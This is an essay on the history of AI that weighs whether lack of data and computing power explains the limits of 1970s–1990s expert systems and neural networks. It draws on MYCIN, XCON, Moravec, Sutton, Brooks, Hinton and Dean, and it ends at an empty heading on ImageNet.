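# Data and computing power as the explanation for the limits of early symbolic and neural AI

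## Two kinds of AI program and the means they had in the 1980s and 1990s

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the next four decades, researchers working on two kinds of program competed for funding and attention. A symbolic system applies inference or search to explicit statements, rules or expressions that a person can read. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between them. A training procedure sets these strengths, called weights, from examples.

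Symbolic and neural AI both came with large promises in the 1980s, and neither lived up to them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that work on both had gone out of academic fashion by the 1990s. Neural networks have since come back, which suggests that a lack of data and computing power, more than wrong ideas, may have limited both kinds of program. If this resource explanation holds only for neural networks, the field was right to leave symbolic methods behind, but if it holds for both, researchers gave up on symbolic methods before they could test them with enough data and computing power.

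### Expert systems

The best-known symbolic programs of the period were expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. One of the first was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base stores the facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them. MYCIN's inference engine contains no medical knowledge.

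Two of MYCIN's rules, which Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives in English translation, are enough to show the working. Slightly shortened, they run:

- If the organism's stain is gram-positive, its shape is round (a coccus) and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus.
- If the culture came from the throat and the organism is streptococcus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that its subtype is not group D.

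When the program needs the subtype, the inference engine looks for rules whose conclusions concern subtypes and finds the throat rule. The physician knows the site of the culture, so the program prompts for it, and the physician types "throat". The throat rule also needs the identity of the organism, which the streptococcus rule can supply from three laboratory observations, so the program prompts for those too. If the physician confirms all three, MYCIN stores "streptococcus" with a certainty of 0.7 and returns to the throat rule. It multiplies the certainty of that rule's weakest condition, now 0.7, by the rule's own certainty of 0.8 and stores "not group D" at 0.56. This is backward chaining, which works from a goal to the evidence for it, whereas forward chaining works from known facts to whatever follows from them.

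A person supplied every number and every condition in that chain. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. R1, also known as XCON, shows more clearly how such rules were written. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers combine the parts of its VAX-11/780 very freely. A typical order listed about 90 parts, and someone had to work out what was missing and how everything fitted together. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes learning the basics from a DEC engineer and two manuals, and writing a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979. He then showed its output to DEC's configuration specialists, discussed each mistake they found, and wrote new rules. By September R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic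 task.

In a trial on 50 orders that autumn, six specialists found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The method could work commercially, but it depended on conversations with specialists, which limited its pace. Getting knowledge out of people and into a program was slow and costly, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

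### The combinatorial explosion

XCON's rules also saved the program from having to search. At each step of a configuration, three rules on average could come next. A program that tried every sequence would face about 59,000 of them after ten steps and 3.5 billion after twenty, and a typical order took about a thousand steps. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little. With three choices per step, a machine a thousand times as fast gets only about six steps further in the same time, because six more steps multiply the number of sequences by 729.

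XCON avoided the explosion because the conditions in its rules nearly always singled out an acceptable next step. It followed a single path through every subtask except one, placing modules in sequence on a data channel called the unibus, which sometimes needed trial and error. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that an order took an average of 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of processor time. Knowledge can therefore substitute for computing power in a symbolic system, so a shortage of either can be mistaken for a shortage of the other.

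The combinatorial explosion had already played a part in a funding crisis. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who worked outside the field, to survey AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with his verdict that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of the major impact once promised. He singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled any advantage from more powerful computers. Programs succeeded where their makers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

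Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up soon afterwards, as Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025). Hardware was part of the dispute from the start. The groups at Edinburgh and Sussex had been pressing for expensive American computers, and Donald Michie of Edinburgh answered Lighthill by asking for more money to buy adequate machines. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", instead replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" was their usual word for a device that reduces it. For McCarthy, the hard problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. Lighthill's arithmetic is sound for a program that searches blindly, but how far it applies to other programs depends on how good heuristics can get, which arithmetic alone cannot settle.

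### Neural networks

A neural network is trained rather than given rules written by people. In the most common form of training (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), people collect examples and label each with the right answer. The program computes an output for an example, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The smallest possible case has one connection. A unit receives a signal of 1 over a connection whose weight is 0.5, so its total input *x* is 0.5. It converts this into an output between 0 and 1 by the formula *y* = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which gives 0.622. The label says 1. The standard recipe comes from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, who define the error for an output *y* and a desired output *d* as

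E = ½(*y* − *d*)²

and change each weight by

Δ*w* = −ε · ∂E/∂*w*

where ∂E/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Here that rate is the product of three terms: the miss (0.622 − 1 = −0.378), the steepness of the output formula at that point (0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235) and the incoming signal (1). The product is about −0.089. With ε at 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.509, and the next time the same signal arrives the output is 0.625 instead of 0.622.

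Each training step improves a neural network only slightly, so training takes many repetitions. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. There are only 64 such rows, but the network needed 1,425 passes through all of them, or more than 91,000 presentations.

The symmetry task also needs hidden units between input and output, and the labels don't specify what those units should output. Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the output. For each unit that a hidden unit feeds, the procedure multiplies the error rate already computed for that unit by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. The sum measures how the hidden unit's output affected the error, and the procedure can then adjust the hidden unit's incoming weights with the same formula as before. Several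 groups found this method independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but the 1986 paper made it widely known.

### Two meanings of "data"

A second experiment in the 1986 paper gave a neural network a problem that a symbolic program could also handle. It used two family trees, one English and one Italian, which together yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". A symbolic system could store a few of these facts and derive the rest from rules such as "a parent's sister is an aunt", if someone wrote the rules. Rumelhart and colleagues gave their network 100 of the facts and no rules. After 1,500 passes through those facts, it completed the remaining four correctly, and one of its hidden units had come to encode which generation a person belonged to.

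For a neural network, data means labelled examples. The corresponding resource for an expert system is the set of rules and facts encoded in its knowledge base. The cases an expert system handles are not data in this sense. MYCIN could have advised on ten thousand patients and ended with the rules it started with, unless a person studied the results and wrote new ones. Labelling an example takes someone who can recognise the right answer, while writing a rule takes someone who can say why it is right, and usually a second person to put it into a form the program can use. Because 750 rules and 64 patterns cannot be compared on a common scale, the statement that both camps "lacked data" combines two separate claims, that networks had too few labelled examples and that expert systems had too little encoded knowledge.

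Computing power is easier to compare. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, estimates that the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second, from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously over those years, but researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines and more of them. Available power then rose, with personal computers reaching 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997, according to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). These figures are for the typical program. A reply to Moravec published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objects that the maximum matters more if the best-equipped researchers drive progress, and that some AI researchers probably had far faster parallel machines before 1990.

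By contrast, LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical deep-learning system could have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled training examples.

### Boom and decline

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985. IBM, General Motors and General Electric built them for internal use. New firms sold "shells" (inference engines with an empty knowledge base), and others sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The market collapsed in the late 1980s. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

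Accounts of the collapse differ in emphasis. IEEE Spectrum blames the specialised hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Senator mentions this too but puts more weight on the programs themselves: they gave unreliable answers at the edge of their rules, could not learn, and cost a great deal to build and maintain, as XCON's owners found. The shells sold poorly because most of the expense lay in the knowledge, not the engine. Hardware explains why the workstation makers failed, but it explains less well why expert systems lost their standing, since shells moved to ordinary personal computers, which were getting faster every year.

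Interest in neural networks had faded earlier, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could handle only a limited range of patterns. Backpropagation revived it in 1986, and practical successes followed. Yann LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten digits, and its descendants were reading bank cheques commercially by 1996. Even so, LeCun and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. One reason was a belief that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist. This belief was mostly wrong, and Rumelhart and colleagues had already reported in 1986 that networks very rarely got stuck this way. The other reason, according to Gao's *A brief history of deep learning*,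 was that networks with several layers did not work well compared with simpler statistical methods such as support vector machines. These separate categories by the boundary that leaves the widest margin.

Statistical methods were also displacing hand-written rules. IBM's speech recognition group had dropped linguistic rules for word-to-word probabilities, which it estimated from whatever text it could find. The largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that the company had made machine-readable while defending itself in an antitrust case. The group used no neural network, but it had far more data than its rivals and a great deal of computing time. In 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By about 1992, Communications of the ACM reports, the statistical approach to analysing sentences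 had become the mainstream.

### Four claims and a test

The resource explanation combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. Each could be tested separately by keeping the method fixed, increasing the resource, and measuring whether performance improves.

| Claim | What to change while the method stays the same |
|---|---|
| Networks lacked compute | Train an old design for longer, or with more units, on modern machines |
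| Networks lacked data | Give an old design many more labelled examples |
| Symbolic systems lacked compute | Run the same inference or search procedure on faster hardware |
| Symbolic systems lacked knowledge | Add rules and facts, and leave the inference engine alone |

The requirement to keep the method fixed is a problem for the resource explanation. Gao lists four reasons Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, has given for why early networks disappointed. Two are about resources: labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. The other two are about technique: researchers chose poor starting weights and the wrong formula for turning a unit's input into its output. If an old network benefits from more data only after someone corrects its starting weights, the added data explains only part of the improvement.

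How performance improves with added resources matters as well as whether it improves. A scaling law is a measured pattern that predicts a system's performance from its size, data or compute. Where one holds, a developer can estimate how much ten times the resource will improve performance before paying for it. A search program facing the combinatorial explosion may also improve steadily with faster hardware, but gain too little from each tenfold increase for the improvement to be useful in practice.

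Other explanations deny that a lack of data and computing power was the main problem for symbolic AI, neural AI, or both. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, a shortage jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins, as his former student Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Lighthill argued that the computation needed for general-purpose search grows too fast for any likely gain in speed to make up for it. Others held that neural networks lacked data and computing power, but that hand-written rules were a mistake that no amount of either could have fixed. Senator puts much of the blame on inflated claims and on products that solved too little of the customer's problem, since even a perfect diagnosis program would have saved doctors little work, because diagnosis is a small part of what they do.

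## The view that slow computers held back all of AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the broadest version of the resource explanation, that slow computers had limited the pace of every kind of AI. He worked on stereo vision as McCarthy's student in the early 1970s, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he quickly saw the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. He argued the general case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). McCarthy replied the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), that he saw no guarantee that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

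Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware, a version of the claim that could be checked against evidence.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) traces this standstill through the machines that AI laboratories bought. Around 1960, the few AI centres had the largest computers available, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Funding shrank around 1970, and the laboratories made do for most of the decade with PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers for $100,000, and by mid-decade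 individual researchers could have Sun-3 workstations for $10,000. Both ran at about 1 MIPS, as did a $1,000 personal computer in 1990. Moravec notes that the weapons laboratories, which had started with similar machines, repeatedly upgraded to new supercomputers.

Lack of money was the main cause, but Moravec also blames habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. That opinion was understandable, because a 1950s computer could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. Moravec argues that arithmetic was a misleading way to compare computers with brains, since a computer does it with very few switching operations, while a person uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He estimates that a brain rewired into arithmetic circuits could calculate a million times faster than the early computers.

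Vision researchers were the first to run short of computing power. On a 1-MIPS machine, a single image filled the memory, and serious analysis took hours. In 1980, the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that navigated by stereo vision, took five hours to cover 30 metres.

### What each tenfold increase bought

Moravec's main evidence is a ladder of abilities from thirty years of computer vision.

| Computer speed | What a vision program can do with live images | Example |
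|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot | Simple feature trackers |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads | Long drives by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including Moravec's |
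| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts out of bins |

The 10,000 MIPS figure at the top of the ladder is an extrapolation. Researchers had written programs that found objects in clutter, but these took an hour or so at 10 MIPS, which is too slow for a robot that has to act on what it sees. At 10,000 MIPS, the same calculation would take about four seconds.

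As the power available to a single AI program doubled yearly in the 1990s, programs that read text, recognised speech and drove across country began to work. Moravec also credits faster computers with the success of a symbolic program, the theorem prover EQP. In 1996 EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

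He noticed that faster machines also changed which kind of program worked best. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were finely hand-crafted to waste no instructions. A 100-MIPS program could weigh its input against a wide range of hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. The good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s ran at 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and learned very little. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. In speech recognition, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II of 1992 learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry.

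If Moravec is right about this, hand-written programs were a sensible choice for slow computers, and faster computers would have made those programs obsolete sooner. The view that slow computers held back all of AI therefore doesn't imply that expert systems would have done well on better hardware.

One weakness of the ladder as evidence is that programs improved along with the machines. Moravec reports that in 1992 his own laboratory found efficiencies and tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold. With hardware power doubling every year, a gain that large takes nearly seven years. The ladder gives the computer speeds at which tasks became feasible with the programs of the day, so it can't separate the contribution of hardware from that of better programming.

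### From the retina to the brain

To work out how far short the early machines had fallen, Moravec needed to know how many computer instructions would match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue. He based his estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function well and robot vision programs did a similar job.

1. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second.
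2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and ten rounds a second take a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

By this estimate, the typical AI program of 1960 to 1990 had one hundred-millionth of the computing power it needed to match a person, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that its method was unsound. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

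The third step is the shakiest. Moravec's first figure, from the early 1970s, was a trillion operations a second, or 1 million MIPS, which he got by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina, scaled up by number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS. Because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, scaling by volume instead raised the figure to 100 million. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised and may not represent the rest of the brain. By Sandberg's count of neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, which would put the total at 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also counted signals between small columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that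 two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume. He later called the extrapolation "risky".

These figures span a factor of ten thousand, but even by the lowest, a 1-MIPS machine was a million times too slow. If the comparison with the brain makes sense at all, the shortage was real. But the estimates can't show that anyone would have known what to run on a faster machine. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, called speed only one necessary condition and pointed out that a Japanese project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but produced little.

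### Fields that were short of knowledge

The sharpest criticism in the commentary came from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked whether the field's pace depends on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If it depends on the typical one, Hanson wrote, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. His example was the Connection Machine CM-2, a grid of tiny processors made by Thinking Machines. Several AI laboratories had received versions with 4,096 processors. During a sabbatical at the company in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one. The program had to repeatedly align two separate grids, and communication between the processors was so slow that he never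 got more than about 40 useful MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He added that other users had the same experience and that the machines stood mostly idle. The episode partly answers Hanson, because it shows how little of a parallel machine's nominal power an AI program could use.

Hanson pressed the point about staffing, and Moravec responded with a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Each researcher has that much power in year 20. If the same budget goes to ten researchers with supercomputers, they have it by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This made the number of attempts people can make a second scarce resource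 in his model, alongside computing power. Hanson replied that if research lost no efficiency as workers were added, the best plan would be to stop at once and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware was cheap enough.

Hanson's other, stronger objection is that Moravec took his examples from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they saw that processor speed limited these fields. They worked instead in fields they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in their programs, and they attributed slow progress to how much knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, faster machines would have helped them little. For instance, on a computer a hundred times as fast, R1 would have configured an order in a second and a half but made the same mistakes.

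Moravec answered that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether hardware also set the pace for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec conceded that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" if a few researchers received an enormous amount of computing power overnight, but maintained that computing power was the pacing factor under existing circumstances.

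That reply left the question about knowledge open. Moravec had good evidence that slow machines held back perception and chess, and EQP extends it to at least one kind of theorem proving, but he had no evidence that they held back expert systems.

### Search, learning and built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the argument about hardware its best-known general form. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available were fixed. That is nearly true over a typical project, when building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake programs full of expert knowledge. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between knowledge and computation,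 but in practice time spent on one is time lost to the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's essay names two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, search and learning. One of his main examples is the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 by massive search, with learning playing no big part, though many readers remember only what the essay says about learning. That program worked on explicit positions and moves, which makes it a symbolic system. Sutton argues against putting in knowledge by hand, not against symbolic methods as such. MYCIN's inference engine is the kind of general machinery he favours, while the rules in its knowledge base are what he warns against. R1 fits the warning even better, because the rules that replaced search brought a large immediate gain and left the program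 with little use for a faster computer.

Search may be able to use any amount of computation without using it well. Lighthill's arithmetic still applies, and Sutton gives no figures for how much each tenfold increase in computation improves the results. His account of the board game Go suggests how programs got round the problem. Search at scale mattered there, but so did a value function, an estimate of how promising a position is, which the program learned by playing against itself. With a good estimate, the program does not have to follow every line of play to the end. Learning thus limited the search, as the rules McDermott wrote had done for R1.

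Sutton's evidence is historical, from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and he took no measurements. Hanson had already set aside three of these four fields as limited by processor speed. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems did the research. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years.

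### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton had left out most of the human effort. His first example was the convolutional network, the standard neural network for labelling images. People designed its front end to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this as well would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the architecture, devise the training regime and label the examples.

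Brooks's second example was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and have colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under changing light. The network had neither. Someone could collect and label enough images to teach it, but Brooks counted that as building knowledge in, just as much as writing a colour-constancy stage by hand.

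Sutton and Brooks agree on the facts more than their titles suggest, since Sutton lists convolution among the few things still built into modern vision networks. They differ over how much it should count as human design. A designer builds in convolution once and it works for every object, whereas an expert system needs new rules for each new kind of case. Brooks's first example therefore shows that human design never disappears, but not that it takes as much work as before. His argument about labels is stronger, because the work of labelling grows with the data.

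Brooks also questioned whether computing power would keep growing. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty, and a self-driving car already needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, against 20 for a human brain. Sutton's argument depends on the price of computation continuing to fall. If developers can get more computation only by spending more, the "total cost" that Brooks wanted to count matters more.

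### Language as a test case

Language is a better test of Hanson's objection than chess or vision, because understanding a text seems to take a lot of knowledge about the world. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language had always been "a holdout for symbolic methods". He calls large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, an amazing and totally unanticipated breakthrough in language. A method that scales with computation had succeeded in a field where a lack of knowledge had seemed to limit progress.

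But the models got their knowledge from text written by people, so Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They allowed enormous scaling, but they will run into the limits of a finite internet. He expects programs that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Patel objected that language models could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers get locked into it. He has left open whether language models will be superseded, saying "We just have to see" in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

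Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, doubts that language could ever be solved without human knowledge. A Go program can generate unlimited games by playing itself. A language program can generate more example summaries, but the facts that go into them have to keep coming from people. Rogers separates a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. The hard reading fails for language models because they need more data as well as more computation. The soft reading also fits them poorly, since they rely on both computation and human knowledge.

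Faster computers alone would therefore not have been enough for language. The knowledge also had to be in a form that a program could learn from without someone interviewing a specialist and writing rules. Moravec's answer to Hanson, which cites trillions of operations and trillions of bytes, fits this outcome better than his claim that hardware determines the pace of progress.

Sutton has shifted his emphasis again and now stresses the lack of new ideas, as McCarthy did in 1976, though he still wants methods that scale with computation. In July 2026 he left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build a program that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. He wrote in the announcement that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

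## The view that neural networks lacked data and computing power while rule-based systems rested on a mistake

Many of the people who built modern neural networks believe that networks were a sound idea held back by a lack of data and computing power, but that hand-written rules were a mistake faster machines could not have fixed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, makes both claims in a single paragraph of *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022). He writes that programs built on logical rules about the world "proved ineffective". Cyc, a project to enter millions of pieces of human knowledge by hand, took a great deal of labour and made little progress towards machines that learn on their own. Neural networks did no better on real problems in the 1990s, but Dean attributes this to computers that were about a million times too slow.

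### Hinton's four reasons

A slide in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* lists Geoffrey Hinton's four reasons why backpropagation failed in 1986. Two are scarce labels and slow computers. These can explain only part of the failure, because the other two reasons are faults of method, namely badly chosen starting weights and the wrong kind of non-linearity (the formula for a unit's output).

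The usual non-linearity of the 1980s, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), has a slope of at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer it crosses. The network that Hinton's group trained in 2012 had seven hidden layers. Across that many layers, the signal would shrink to at most 0.25⁷ of its original strength, or about one part in 16,000, unless large weights compensated. The weights nearest the input would then barely change. A rectified linear unit, *y* = max(0, *x*), has a slope of 1 whenever *x* is positive, so it passes the signal back at full strength.

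Backpropagation also multiplies the signal by the weights, so their starting values matter. Small weights shrink the signal further, and large ones can make it grow out of control. A much faster computer could compensate for some of this by taking more training steps, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and method.

Hinton has given different explanations for the limits of early neural networks. His talk abstract *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* blames scarce labels and the difficulty of optimising the weights, but not slow computers. The remedy he offers is pre-training, in which the network first learns to model unlabelled data, one layer at a time, so that backpropagation only has to refine weights that are already sensible. His Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, instead calls the increase in computing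 power "the deciding factor" and gives technical advances a smaller part.

Pre-training is some evidence for that second opinion. According to Hinton's slides, training can succeed without it, and it helps mainly when there are few labels compared with the number of weights. It was a stopgap for networks that lacked data. Rectified units were not a stopgap, since Hinton's group used them in every hidden layer of its 2012 network.

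### What people expected around 1990

Researchers documented the shortage of computing power at the time, rather than inventing it afterwards to excuse a failure. Between October 1987 and February 1988, several panels of specialists reviewed the field for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), which published their findings, measured machines by how many connections they could process per second and compared the results with estimates for animals.

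| Machine or animal | Connections per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 25,000 |
| Sun-3 workstation | 250,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| Fly | about 1 billion |
| Human | about 10¹⁶ |

The panels concluded that hardware was limiting important applications and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, the study recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years.

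The study's own survey of applications is harder to interpret. Researchers described 77 applications to the panels, which picked 11 for closer review. Only four of those were in use, and all four ran on personal computers. This could mean that something other than hardware was holding networks back. But the panels said researchers used cheap personal computers because they had no funding, in which case they had probably chosen problems small enough for those machines.

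The panels also predicted no major hardware bottleneck for about the next five years, provided that speed and memory developed together. They expected new chips to reach about 10¹² connections a second. If chips had reached that speed, researchers would have had Dean's millionfold improvement on a Sun-3 by about 1994. Dean says such machines arrived in about 2008.

The study's general conclusions do not mention a shortage of labelled data, though by later standards the shortage was extreme. One of the networks it describes learned to use sonar to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor. It trained on 104 examples and got 90% of another 104 right. A second classified vowels from about 330 recordings of 67 speakers, half of them set aside for testing, and did exactly as well as the best conventional program. The image collection that Hinton's group used in 2012 had more than 11,000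 times as many examples as the sonar network's training set, so his estimate that data sets were "thousands of times too small" is about right.

Dean had reached this view as a student. Synced's *Jeff Dean's 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) describes his eight-page thesis, *Parallel Implementation of Neural Network Training*, which compares two ways of dividing backpropagation among processors. In the first, every processor holds a copy of the whole network and works on its own share of the examples. In the second, each processor holds part of the network, and the examples pass from one processor to the next. Dean was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let networks solve more interesting problems, though in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* he told Patel he remembered the number as 32. If networks actually needed a million times more computing power, 64 processors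 would have been too few by a factor of more than 15,000.

Danny Hillis, who built the Connection Machine, made a similar mistake with a much larger computer. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, Hillis recalls that people did run neural networks on it, but that it was thousands of times too slow to make them work. He puts his error at a factor of a thousand, "maybe a million". Dean and Hillis were right, before the evidence came in, that neural networks needed more computing power, but neither knew how much more.

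### Were the ideas ready by 1991?

If hardware was the main obstacle, the methods should have existed long before they succeeded. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group worked at the Technical University of Munich, argues in *Deep Learning* (2019) that his laboratory published many of the basic ideas behind today's networks in 1990 and 1991, when computers were about a million times slower per dollar. He says these ideas included a form of pre-training and an early relative of the transformer, the design behind current language models. He reports that by 1993 his pre-training method had solved tasks that required more than 1,000 successive steps of computation, when most networks managed fewer than ten.

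Schmidhuber is arguing for his own priority, and his chronology includes many later inventions. His student Sepp Hochreiter showed in a 1991 thesis that error signals in deep networks tend to shrink or explode, the problem behind both faults of method on Hinton's list. The group's solution, a network called Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) with paths along which the error can travel unchanged, appeared in a technical report in 1995 and a journal in 1997. The version now in general use dates from 1999–2000, and a training procedure that suited it to speech followed in 2006. Google's translation service adopted LSTM in 2016, after computing had become, by Schmidhuber's estimate, another thousand times cheaper than in the early 2000s.

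So the principles were old by the time they produced good results, but nobody in 1991 had a complete method that needed only a faster computer. The shortage of data and computing power explains the delay after 2000 much better than it explains the delay during the 1990s.

### ImageNet and the graphics processor

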